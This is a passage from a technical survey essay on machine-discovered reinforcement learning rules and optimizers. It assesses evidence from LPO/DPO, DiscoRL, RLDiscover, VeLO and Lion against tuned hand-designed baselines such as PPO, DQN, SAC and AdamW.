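For a good action with an advantage of A = 1, PPO's usual setting abruptly stops the push towards the action once its probability has risen by 20%. Under DPO the push fades gradually, to 94% of full strength when the probability has risen by half and 42% when it has tripled. For an action with A = 4, the push is already down to 42% when the probability has risen by half. This faster fade makes sense because very large advantages may come from errors in the critic.

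For a bad action with A = −1, PPO stops lowering the probability once it has fallen by 20%. DPO keeps lowering it to about 56% of its old value, but raises it again if it falls further. For an action with A = −2, the turning point is higher, at about 70%. The worse an action looks, the less DPO lets its probability fall in one update, so the agent doesn't give up on it too quickly.

Lu and colleagues call this push back up "rollback", and credit the term to a hand-designed variant of PPO from 2020. The two features together also keep the policy more random during training, which researchers usually do by adding a randomness bonus to the objective. These ingredients were familiar, but DPO seems to combine them in a new way, with different treatment for good and bad actions and a push that fades as the advantage grows.

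Lu and colleagues also have the best evidence that they understood what their search had found. DPO keeps only two features of the learned function, yet it performed as well as LPO. The map also showed sharp spikes around r = 1, but adding them to the formula did not help, so they were probably side effects of the network's design. Nobody managed to simplify the other learned networks in this way. The function's few inputs made the simplification feasible, but they also limited how much the search could discover.

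### Did the search space already contain the answer?

When a search returns DQN's loss, one could take the result as proof that the method works. A method that can recover a rule people needed years to develop might also find a good rule that nobody knows. A less favorable reading is that the researchers had already put the answer into the search space.

The less flattering reading has much in its favor. Co-Reyes and colleagues fixed the replay buffer (a store of past experience), the slowly updated copy of the network and the way agents choose actions, all of which are parts of DQN. They also provided networks that output one value per action, and an operation that takes the maximum of a list. The search then had to connect seven operations in the right way. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023), which reused this search space unchanged, shows DQN as a single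 point in it. The space left out many other good rules, including PPO, which the search could not have returned however long it ran. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) had to add four operations and change the inputs in five ways to write PPO, SAC and three other rules in the same language.

On the other hand, seven choices from a list of 26 operations allow about eight billion sequences, before counting the ways to connect them. Many of these are invalid, and several graphs can compute the same loss, so the odds of finding DQN's loss were better than one would expect from that count. But a search that covers some 20,000 programs can't find a formula in a space this large by enumeration. The result also depended on the tasks, since the discount factor appeared only when they included the lunar lander as well as CartPole. Scores from trained agents were clearly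 guiding the search. A useful control would be to sample 20,000 random programs from the same space and check whether DQN's loss still appears.

Both readings can be true, because a search can only return rules that its space contains. A rediscovery is more impressive when the designers left more undecided. By that standard, LPG's value-like predictions are more impressive than the rediscovery of DQN's loss, because Oh and colleagues included a prediction in the design but gave the search neither the concept of value nor a formula for computing it.

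The results also depended on where the search started. Searches from scratch mostly found known ideas or weaker rules, while searches that started from DQN or PPO improved on those algorithms. Lu and colleagues tried both. Their search near PPO used four graphics processors for two days, and their search from scratch used 350 TPUs for the same time. The rule found from scratch limits updates at a threshold, much as PPO does, but only for bad actions, and agents trained with it did far worse than those trained with LPO. This pattern fits the manual path, in which people use search to refine their own rules, at least as well as it fits Clune's thesis. However, the searches from scratch were small, and Lu and colleagues report that performance was still improving when theirs ended.

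## What does DiscoRL show about scale and transfer?

The search for LPG used toy tasks, and agents trained with the resulting rule did worse overall on Atari than agents trained with A2C. DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), from a Google DeepMind team that includes several of LPG's creators, applies much the same idea to dozens of complex games at once. The team reports that the resulting rules outperform many existing RL algorithms, train good agents in games outside the search, and improve when the search includes more environments. These results would support the earlier claims that discovered rules transfer to unseen tasks and get better as the search grows.

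### From random targets to a frozen rule

Each DiscoRL agent is a neural network that receives an observation and outputs a policy, along with extra predictions that, as in LPG, have no preset meaning. According to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), these predictions consist of 600 numbers in an agent trained with the released rule, compared with 30 in LPG's agents. The agent also has further outputs for each possible action and an ordinary estimate of the return.

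A second network, the meta-network, determines how the agent changes. It takes a stretch of the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and extra predictions. Each update moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. For example, if the agent jumps with probability 0.3 and the target is 0.5, the update makes jumping more likely. The meta-network also has a memory that lasts from one update to the next, so the targets can depend on how training has gone so far.

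The meta-network starts the search with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. The search trains hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment, and all share the same meta-network. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that an agent in DeepMind's search trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before a new one replaced it.

The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform after their updates, then backpropagates through those updates to compute the meta-gradient. It uses this gradient to adjust the meta-network's weights in the direction that improves the population's performance. Over many rounds, the meta-network's targets, which start out random, become useful.

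The researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. As with LPG, the same weights can train agents that differ in their observations, networks and number of actions.

### Making the meta-gradient affordable

For the plain update θ' = θ − α∇L_η(θ), the chain rule gives

dθ'/dη = (I − αH) dθ/dη − αM

Here H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the agent's parameters, M contains the mixed second derivatives with respect to θ and η, and I is the identity matrix. In the earlier example with one number, H = 1 and M = −1, so the derivative is 0.5 after one update and 0.75 after two. For an agent with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so software computes only the product of H with one vector at a time, which is all the chain rule needs.

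Automatic differentiation has two modes. Reverse mode runs the calculation, stores the intermediate results, and works backwards through them. A single backward pass gives the effect of every input on one output, which suits ordinary training, where the loss is one number and the network has millions of parameters. Forward mode computes the derivative alongside the calculation, so it doesn't need to store the intermediate results, but each pass covers only one direction of change in the inputs.

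Standard code for meta-gradients uses reverse mode twice, once for the agent's own gradient and again for the derivative of that gradient, so it also has to store the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) showed how to avoid storing them. H, the matrix of second derivatives, is symmetric, so multiplying it by a vector v from the left or the right gives the same numbers. The product is also the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction v. Forward mode can compute this rate because it involves only one direction.

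The loss L = x²y has gradient (2xy, x²), which equals (4, 1) at x = 1 and y = 2. If x rises by 0.01, the gradient becomes (4.04, 1.0201), a change of about (4, 2) per unit of x. Forward mode gives exactly (4, 2), the first column of H, without storing the steps of the inner backward pass.

Kemaev and colleagues tested the method on language models with between 57 and 306 million parameters, using three kinds of meta-learning task. The memory needed for intermediate results fell by about 75% in most settings and by more than 90% in the best ones. Each outer step also ran up to 25% faster, with a median gain of 12%. Part of the improvement came from saving the inner gradients, a separate technique that the baseline did not use. The tests did not include DiscoRL, so its savings may have been different. Oh and colleagues combined the method with several others, such as lowering numerical precision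 and moving parameters off the chip until they are needed.

More efficient differentiation still doesn't let the search cover an agent's entire lifetime. Memory grows with the number of updates, because the computer keeps a copy of the agent's parameters for each one it works back through. The main tests by Kemaev and colleagues used only two, four or eight updates, and a search that short can still favor rules that bring quick gains over rules that work better in the long run. Over long chains of updates, meta-gradients can also explode because learning amplifies small disturbances, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They wanted a rule for repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the opponent learns too. Their search added random noise to the rule's outputs and reinforced the changes that led to better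 results than in comparable lifetimes, so it never had to differentiate through learning.

DiscoRL needed a lot of compute even with these savings. Gaspard and Luo both report that the search for Disco103, the larger of its two rules, used 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours. That is about 123,000 core-hours, roughly 320 times what the search for LPG used, ignoring differences between the chips. The amount of experience grew much less. By Gaspard's count, the smaller rule, Disco57, reached its best version after about 600 million steps in each of 57 games, or 34 billion in total, compared with LPG's ten billion. Much of the extra compute presumably went into larger agents that learn from images.

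### Which tasks were really unseen?

Oh and colleagues discovered Disco57 on 57 Atari games. For Disco103, they added two more collections of tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30.

| Tasks | What they are | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari57 | 57 classic video games | In the search | In the search |
| ProcGen | 16 games with randomly generated levels | Unseen | In the search |
| DMLab-30 | 30 first-person tasks in 3D | Unseen | In the search |
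| Crafter | A survival game in a 2D world | Unseen | Unseen |
| NetHack | A dungeon game | Unseen | Unseen |
| Sokoban | A box-pushing puzzle | Unseen | Unseen |

A high Atari score is therefore not evidence of transfer for either rule. Although the agent starts from scratch, the search had already shaped the rule to train good agents on those games. Luo describes Disco103 as having reached state-of-the-art results on Atari and ProcGen, but its meta-training tasks included both, so its ProcGen score isn't evidence of transfer either. These scores show that the search worked, and they may matter to someone who wants a good Atari agent.

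The evidence for transfer comes from tests of Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and of both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the rules performed well on unseen tasks with their weights unchanged, even where the observations and actions were very different from those in the search. They also report good results for agents with far more parameters and training data than those used to discover the rules. This matters because a rule discovered with small agents would be much less useful if it worked only for them.

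This is stronger evidence than LPG's results on Atari. DeepMind says DiscoRL's agents beat or roughly match the state of the art on several hard benchmarks. "Roughly match" may include scoring below it on some of them, and all of these tasks are games or game-like simulations.

### More environments, or better ones?

Oh and colleagues say that DiscoRL's performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of its training environments, and with total experience. This is the most direct support so far for Clune's hypothesis that searches can find better learning rules as compute grows.

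The cause of the improvement is less clear. Disco103's search had 46 more tasks than Disco57's, but the new tasks were also of different kinds, and DeepMind describes them as more challenging. Comparing the two rules therefore can't separate the effects of number, variety and difficulty. A thousand more Atari-style games should help if the gains came from the number of tasks, but they might add very little if the gains came from variety or difficulty. Two rules are also too few to show whether the gains are leveling off.

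Outsiders cannot easily compare Disco103 with Disco57 on new tasks. DeepMind released its code and the weights of Disco103, so anyone can train agents with that rule. But to get Disco57, they would have to repeat its search, which took 34 billion steps. None of the outside tests from 2026 did this.

The closest thing to a replication is Gaspard's *GREMLIN*, which repeated the discovery procedure with small agents and computer-generated games. In each game, a random neural network calculated the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Half of the reward depended on whether the agent chose the same action as a second random network, and the other half on a third random network's score for the resulting state. Gaspard kept games in which a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple patterns of action, and used 16 of them in the search. The search ran for 225 million agent steps,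 less than 1% of Disco57's experience, and took about 616 GPU-hours.

The discovered rule trained better agents than its random starting version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. So DeepMind's procedure can find something useful with a small budget and games that nobody designed individually. Still, DQN beat the new rule on most games, including all six human-designed ones. The results also varied a lot. In Space Invaders, three agents trained with the new rule scored close to DQN's average of 297, while two scored 19 and 34.

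This was a single discovery run, and Gaspard can't say whether more varied games or a longer search would have closed the gap. He proposes running two searches with the same number of steps, one that keeps returning to a fixed set of games and one that keeps adding new ones. Comparing them would separate the benefit of new environments from the benefit of more experience, which is necessary to support the scaling claim.

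### Disco103 in small tests

Gaspard also compared Disco103 itself with DQN on the six human-designed tasks. Five agents per method trained for 4 million steps on each task. The table gives their average returns and those for the random rule that Gaspard's search started from.

| Task | Random rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
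| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four tasks and Disco103 on two, though Disco103's lead in Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. DQN is an old rule, so this looks like a poor result for a supposedly state-of-the-art one. The result is worse because all four Atari games were used in the search that produced Disco103. The only new games were Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) and LunarLander, and DQN did better on both.

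But the conditions were very different from those in DeepMind's evaluation. Gaspard's Atari agents received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of images, and had small networks without the convolutional layers that DeepMind used. DeepMind trained each Atari agent for 200 million steps. Gaspard's four million may be too few for Disco103, whose average score in Qbert rose from 327 after half a million steps to 874 at the end. Disco103 also outperformed the random rule on every task, though only barely in Breakout. The test is good evidence that Disco103 is not a reliable replacement for DQN in small, low-compute experiments, but much weaker evidence about large agents with long training.

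Luo tested Disco103 on other small tasks, with equally mixed results. In a large version of Catch, where a paddle catches a falling ball, Disco103's agents reached an average return of 0.974 out of 1. A2C did about as well at 0.970, and PPO reached 0.908 and DQN 0.884. Disco103 was also faster, needing about 133,000 steps to reach 90% of its final return, while the others needed between 246,000 and 351,000. With a lower learning rate, Disco103 reached 0.995 but took about 500,000 steps to get to 90% of that, so a comparison at a single learning rate could make it look either fast or slow.

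Disco103 beat DQN 0.939 to 0.769 in a version of Catch that never ends, but lost 0.731 to 0.964 in Tracking, another endless task.

Disco103 did especially badly when rewards were rare. In DeepSea, an agent has to make the right move at every step to reach the goal, so longer versions are much harder to solve by luck. With 14 steps and 12,000 attempts, 6 of 15 Disco103 agents found the goal at least once, compared with 75 of 100 trials of random moves. With 16 steps, none of the Disco103 agents did, compared with 32 of 100 random trials. The Disco103 agents probably became too committed to other moves before seeing the reward. A2C found the goal more often than Disco103 at both lengths, but didn't learn to reach it reliably either.

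One of Luo's comparisons shows that results can depend heavily on parts of the agent other than the learning rule, in this case DQN's store of past steps. Halfway through training in Catch, Luo suddenly reversed the effects of the actions. Disco103 adapted far better than DQN when DQN was learning from a store of 100,000 past steps, most of which reflected the old controls. When Luo cut the store to about 28,700 steps, to match Disco103's, DQN came out slightly ahead. DQN's lead grew when Luo emptied the store at the moment of the change.

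Luo also tried Disco103 on the full version of Pong, where none of 30 agents made real progress. Pong was one of the games used in the search, so this can hardly be a failure to transfer to a new game. In the agents Luo examined, the first layer of the network had stopped responding to the screen, which suggests that something was wrong with the setup.

### Learning alongside another agent

DeepMind's search trained each agent in its own environment, with no other learner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 in teams of agents that learn together. Over more than 1,800 runs, it mostly compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a first test on three simple multi-agent games, MAPPO earned more reward than Disco103 with all eight random seeds in each game.

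Later results depended on how long the agents trained. In a navigation task, two agents have to be at their own goals at the same time. Disco103's teams were far behind MAPPO's after about 131,000 steps, but had a slightly higher return after about a million (1.83 compared with 1.74). The evidence for this reversal is borderline (p = 0.053 on an exact test over 12 pairs of runs). MAPPO's teams still completed the task more often, in 95% of episodes compared with 68% for Disco103's. Luo and Li think Disco103's agents settled on a compromise that kept their total distance from the goals small without getting both of them there.

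Which rule did better also depended on the partner in Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver soup. With the partners they had trained with, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 and Disco103's scored 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents scored 10.0 and MAPPO's scored 3.0. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's agents had learned rigid habits, while Disco103's stayed more flexible. Consistent with this, MAPPO's agents and their new partners got in each other's way more than twice as often.

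Disco103's agents may instead have done better with strangers because they had learned less. About 95% of Disco103's score came from two of the ten partners, which follow a script for cooking and delivering soup. With these two partners, untrained agents scored about 64, Disco103's trained agents scored 47, and MAPPO's scored 11. Training made both worse, so agents apparently did best by not interfering with these partners.

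The comparison is also between whole systems, which differ in their networks and their use of past experience as well as in the learning rule. Luo is an author of both this study and the single-agent one, so the outside evidence comes from fewer independent sources than the number of runs suggests. Still, the evidence shows that a rule's success in single-player games is a poor guide to its performance in teams.

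### The parts people still designed

The results on LunarLander and Catch are enough to establish that a frozen Disco103 can train competent agents on tasks, inputs and networks that were not part of its search. The stronger claim that it transfers well enough to replace hand-designed rules has not held up in small experiments, and nobody outside DeepMind has tested it at the scale of the original evaluation. The scaling claim depends on DeepMind's own results, which are encouraging but don't yet show what kind of growth helps or how long the improvement continues.

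The discovered rule is also only part of what trains the agent. People designed the store of past experience and the optimizer that turns the loss into updates to the agent's weights, and they chose the discount factor. The agent's ordinary value estimate is trained on targets computed with Retrace, a published method for learning from old experience. A fixed formula compresses large values, so that 1,000 becomes about 32. People also designed the meta-network's memory and chose what information the network receives.

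The search contributed something beyond these parts. When Luo repeatedly reset the rule's memory to zero in the large version of Catch, the average return fell from 0.974 to 0.790. In the ordinary version, the complete rule worked with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size, but without its memory it failed when rewards were much smaller than normal. Researchers usually solve this problem by adding a normalization step, and the search seems to have found part of a solution by itself. In a small version of Breakout, however, the memory did not affect the range of reward sizes that the rule could handle.

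People also made all 103 environments. Each benchmark used in a search makes the next rule harder to judge, because its tasks no longer count as unseen. Adding ProcGen and DMLab-30 left Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban as the unseen tasks for Disco103. A much larger search would need many more environments for training and held-out testing. People would have to build them or develop a generator far better than Gaspard's random networks.

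## Have discovered rules beaten hand-designed ones in fair comparisons and in use?

Discovered rules have beaten hand-designed ones in many published tests, but their lead usually shrinks when the hand-designed rule is well implemented and carefully tuned. Nobody outside DeepMind has repeated its DiscoRL comparisons at full scale, so they don't settle the question. Papers on other searches give more detail about their baselines, and some of their results have been tested independently.

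### What makes a comparison fair

Every learning rule has settings, such as the learning rate, and a good rule with bad settings can lose to a worse rule with good ones. The standard optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) for training language models is AdamW, which is hand-designed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that several papers had compared their new optimizers with AdamW at a learning rate taken from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Several of those papers had claimed a twofold speedup for their own optimizers.

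For a fair comparison, each optimizer has to be tuned separately, because the best settings can differ. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the best value for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Using 0.1 for both would have put the first optimizer at a disadvantage.

If a test reuses tasks from the search, the fair baseline is a hand-designed rule tuned on the same tasks with the same budget.

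RL results also vary a lot with the random seed, and searching for rules makes this a bigger problem because it selects the highest scores. Suppose a search ends with five equally good programs, trains each with three seeds and keeps the one with the highest average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of s, an average of three has a standard error of s/√3, or 0.58s. The highest of five such averages will be about 0.67s above the true value on average, so the winner will appear to beat a hand-designed rule that is exactly as good. Training the winner again before reporting its score largely removes this bias. The search is random too, so ideally researchers would repeat all of it, but few have enough compute.

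Finally, unless later uses will repay the cost of the search, the hand-designed rule should get the same amount of compute for tuning.

### Weak and strong starting points

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite working implementations of PPO, DQN and SAC. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a hand-designed rule for continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. It trains two networks to estimate returns, uses the lower of the two estimates, and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random.

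They divided each algorithm into five parts: how it processes observations, the target for its value estimates, the loss for those estimates, the loss for the policy, and any bonus for exploration. The search first changes one part at a time, focusing on parts where changes have helped. Later the language model can change several parts together. Each search tests about 230 programs by training agents for 50,000 steps with one seed. About 18 go on to 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five to a million steps with three. Testing takes about 87 GPU-hours per search, compared with an estimated 1,330 if every program trained in full. These figures don't include the language model's computation.

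The evolved programs scored higher than their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. When the search started from Li and colleagues' own SAC, the median gain over 17 tasks was 39.8%. For nine of these tasks, which involve simulated walking and running, they also started the search from public SAC code, such as the CleanRL implementation. On those nine, the median gain was 20.1% when the search started from their own SAC and only 2.6% when it started from the public code. The table shows average returns over three seeds.

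| Task | Own SAC | Evolved from own SAC | Public SAC | Evolved from public SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker walk | 680 | 971 | 968 | 973 |
| Walker run | 488 | 586 | 753 | 773 |
| Quadruped walk | 932 | 940 | 925 | 941 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 2,361 | 2,833 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
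| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5,166 | 5,644 |

On four tasks (Cheetah run, Walker run, HalfCheetah and Ant), the program evolved from the researchers' own SAC implementation scored below the unmodified public code. On HalfCheetah, the search raised the return by 78%, but the final return was still almost 2,000 points below that of the public code. Much of the gain on these tasks therefore came from making up for a weak implementation.

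The gains over the public code are also small compared with the noise. Li and colleagues calculate that six of the nine gains are smaller than the combined spread of the two sets of seeds. But all nine are positive, which would have a 1 in 512 chance of happening if each were equally likely to be positive or negative. Li and colleagues also retrained the winning programs instead of reporting the scores used to select them. The search probably improves strong SAC code a little, with larger gains on a few tasks such as Ant.

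Search results also vary from run to run. In Walker2d, the search that started from the weaker code ended well ahead of the one that started from the stronger code. For another experiment, Li and colleagues ran three more searches on HalfCheetah, and the winners averaged about 11,400, slightly more than the public code. The table reports only one search per task, so the comparison could easily have come out differently for some tasks.

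The largest gains come from robot-arm tasks. In one of them, pushing an object, the average return rose from 5 to 1,825, but that average covers three agents that scored 240, 4,459 and 776. In a pick-and-place task, one agent scored 2,887, while the other two learned nothing and scored 3 and 4.

The robot-arm programs also changed more than the learning rule. They gave agents extra reward for intermediate progress, such as getting closer to the object, and added features like distance to the observations. These changes put knowledge about the task into the program. People often add such rewards by hand, so a fair comparison would give ordinary SAC the same additions.

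Li and colleagues ran the public SAC code with fixed settings and did not tune it with as much compute as their search used. One search took 87 GPU-hours and a full three-seed test takes about 5.8, so the same compute could have tested 15 different settings in full, or many more in shorter runs. The difference in tuning matters because they evolved a separate program for each task and scored it on that same task.

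Li and colleagues tested transfer by running four of the evolved programs on all nine walking and running tasks. The program evolved on Humanoid did best, beating their own SAC on seven of the eight other tasks, but it beat the public code on only three (Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). A program evolved on Walker2d beat their own SAC on only two of eight, which they attribute to its use of fixed step counts to decide when to change strategy. A later search found a better program to replace it, but they did not test that one for transfer.

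Perhaps the most useful result is that the best program in 16 of the 17 SAC tasks replaced the squared error in the value loss with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors, such as the Huber loss. Eight of the nine best PPO and DQN programs made a similar change. The original DQN already used this idea, but its repeated appearance suggests that squared error is a poor choice for SAC. A researcher could add a Huber loss to the public code to measure how much of the gain it explains.

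### Which ways of searching generalize?

RLDiscover started from hand-designed code, while the searches for LPG and DiscoRL trained a network to serve as the rule. Goldie and colleagues compared these approaches on the same problems, using LPG, LPO and two learned optimizers for RL agents. The simpler optimizer receives only a weight's value, its gradient and averages of past gradients. The other, OPEN, also receives information such as how far training has progressed and whether a neuron has stopped responding.

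For each of these, they began with a network found by evolution or, for LPG, by meta-gradients. They then tried distillation, training a network of the same size, a smaller network or a readable formula to copy the first network's outputs. Distillation used made-up inputs, so it needed no further experience from the environments. Alternatively, they used the language model o3-mini to generate new rules in code, starting from PPO or a hand-designed optimizer.

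Most of the searches used either a simulated four-legged robot or a set of four small Atari-style games. The unseen tasks included other robots, balancing a pole and a survival game. Which method worked best depended mainly on the number of inputs:

| What the search had to find | On familiar tasks | On unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's drift function (LPO) | Networks and their copies clearly beat the language model | The language model did best |
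| Simple optimizer | The language model did best | The language model did best |
| OPEN without memory | The language model and the formulas failed badly | Same-size copies sometimes helped a little |
| OPEN with memory | The learned network did well | The language model beat the learned network |

These results favor hand design more than one might expect. The language model's versions of LPO were all close to PPO, and its best replacement for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam, the hand-designed optimizer from which AdamW derives. The model found this version early in the search, and later attempts to use more of OPEN's inputs made it much worse. The networks differed more from human designs and did worse on unseen tasks. They appear to have fitted their training tasks too closely.

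But the optimizers proposed by the language model used a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment, while the learned networks were not tuned this way. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly adapts those optimizers to the test tasks. Some of their advantage on unseen tasks may therefore come from tuning the learning rate. Someone who can't tune on a new task might be better off with a learned network.

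The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Evolving a network requires a large number of training runs, while the language model typically tests tens of candidates. Goldie and colleagues recommend a language model when the rule has few inputs that are easy to understand, a good starting algorithm exists, and people can tune the result on the new task. For rules with many inputs, they consider learned networks practically the only option, and they suggest trying a same-size copy of any network that doesn't need a long memory. They also found little evidence that turning a network into a formula makes it generalize better.

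They trained 16 agents for each result, many more than Li and colleagues did, but ran each search only once, so a lucky or unlucky search could change the ranking. They also measured returns relative to those of the learned networks, so the study is better evidence about which search to use than about whether any of the discovered rules beats a well-tuned PPO.

### Learned optimizers as a parallel case

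Optimizers have a longer record of large searches and independent tests than RL rules do. They are also easier to compare, because most tests train a network on fixed data, which is less erratic than RL.

The largest attempt was VeLO, a neural network that computes the weight changes for other networks. Its developers trained it on thousands of tasks, using over 4,000 TPU-months. That is more than 20 times the core-hours of the search for Disco103, counting each TPU as one core. They reported that on half the tasks in their own benchmark, VeLO was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. They also said users would have no settings to adjust.

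In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested these claims on four tasks from the MLCommons benchmark: recognizing images, predicting clicks on ads, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting properties of molecules. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. Within the time limit, Adam reached the target for performance on the training data in all four tasks, but VeLO reached it in only one.

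VeLO did better on held-out data, reaching the target in three tasks, while no hand-designed optimizer reached it in more than two. Rezk and colleagues think this may be partly because VeLO takes longer per step. It therefore completes fewer steps before time runs out, and on some of these tasks stopping early prevents overfitting. When they limited the number of steps instead of the time, Adam scored higher than VeLO on held-out data too.

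VeLO's results also depend on a setting, the number of steps it will run, which the user has to give it in advance. One version of LPG similarly received the length of the agent's lifetime. On the ad-click task, VeLO reached the training target when given three quarters of the expected number of steps, but not when given the full number. The opposite happened on the molecule task. The best value therefore depends on the task, and finding it takes extra runs.

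Four tasks are a small sample, but the comparison favored VeLO because nobody tuned the other optimizers. If VeLO trains models no faster than Adam, using it will never save the 4,000 TPU-months spent training it. That spending would then be justified only if the better results on held-out data are worth the money.

Lion is a more successful example. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it by evolving short programs, starting from AdamW. For a weight with gradient g and a running average m of past gradients, Lion computes

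u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

and then updates the average to 0.99m + 0.01g. Apart from weight decay, each weight moves by exactly one learning rate in the direction opposite to u. If m is 0.2 and the new gradient is −1, the sum is 0.08, so u is +1 and the weight keeps following the average. If the new gradient is −3, the sum is −0.12 and the weight turns around. Lion stores only one running average per weight, whereas AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory.

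The search used about 3,000 TPU-days. Chen and colleagues ran a control that was missing from RLDiscover, tuning the constants in AdamW with four times the compute. The search still found programs that did better on the small training tasks. Starting from AdamW was important, however. The best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW on a task that needed little compute.

The search also overfit to small tasks. Each program trained a small model in under 20 minutes, but the real tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. As the search continued, programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, and this began early in half of 50 searches. To counter this, the researchers tested promising programs on larger tasks before choosing one, then removed its redundant parts.

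Chen and colleagues report that Lion cut the compute for pretraining some image models by a factor of up to five. For language models, they report that Lion performed as well as or better than Adam and cut compute by a factor of up to two, although the difference was not statistically significant on some large text datasets.

Wen and colleagues tested such claims more strictly by comparing 11 optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no further change helped. Lion performed roughly as well as AdamW. It was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster, but it did worse relative to AdamW as the models grew. The search therefore found an optimizer that nearly matches AdamW and uses less memory, but the large savings in compute did not appear for language models.

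Strict tuning also shrank the lead of new hand-designed optimizers. The fastest optimizers in these tests were hand-designed, including Muon and Soap, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. In another careful benchmark from 2025, two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because that study updated the weights after smaller batches of data.

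Scaling to larger models is a particular worry for discovered rules because the search has to use small models to keep compute manageable. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that an optimizer found this way will transfer only if the small tasks resemble the large ones in the relevant respects, such as how noisy the gradients are. The same should hold for RL rules.

### Which rules do companies use?

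Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, say that Lion runs in production systems such as the model that predicts clicks on Google's search ads. A company with a working system has little reason to change its optimizer unless the new one saves money or improves results. Production use is therefore better evidence of practical value than another benchmark score, although this report of it comes from Lion's own developers.

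Human researchers designed the standard optimizers for large language models. In 2025, Wen and colleagues described AdamW as the standard for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They named one notable exception, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon, another human-designed optimizer.

People also designed the best-known RL rules for language models. OpenAI used PPO to train early versions of ChatGPT. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, which its researchers had developed from PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the separate value network that PPO uses.

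Lion came out in early 2023 but did not become the standard optimizer, and the better explanation seems to be that it is no faster than a well-tuned AdamW. Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation, because AI companies can adopt a new optimizer quickly if they expect it to help. Muon, for example, appeared in 2024 and was being used to train a leading model by 2025. Slow adoption is a plausible explanation for DiscoRL's limited use, since DiscoRL is only a year old.

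Another reply is that companies disclose little about their training methods. A company that had found a better learning rule would have good reason to keep it secret, so a technical report that doesn't mention one is only weak evidence that the company has none. But secrecy isn't evidence in favor of discovered rules either. The published tests of LPG, DiscoRL and RLDiscover used games and simulators, so we can't tell from them how well these rules would train a language model.

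Companies may also have had little incentive to adopt a better RL rule. Pretraining accounted for over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, according to Wen and colleagues, and the RL stage that turned it into R1 was comparatively cheap. If RL makes up 5% of the cost, halving it saves 2.5% overall, which may not justify the risk of replacing a method that engineers understand. The incentive grows as companies spend a larger share of their compute on RL, or if the rule produces more capable models instead of just cheaper ones.

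## Do language models that write learning algorithms support the same thesis?

Since 2024, many searches for learning algorithms have used a language model to write the candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the usual loop. The language model writes modified versions of some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, runs and scores each new program, and the best programs go into the next round of prompts.

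This is still evolution, but a language model makes the mutations. Sygkounas and colleagues argue that random edits would rarely produce a working RL algorithm, because the parts of a training program depend on one another, so even a small change can break it. A language model can rewrite a whole part and adjust the rest to match. The search can therefore make progress with about a hundred candidates, whereas Co-Reyes and colleagues needed about 20,000.

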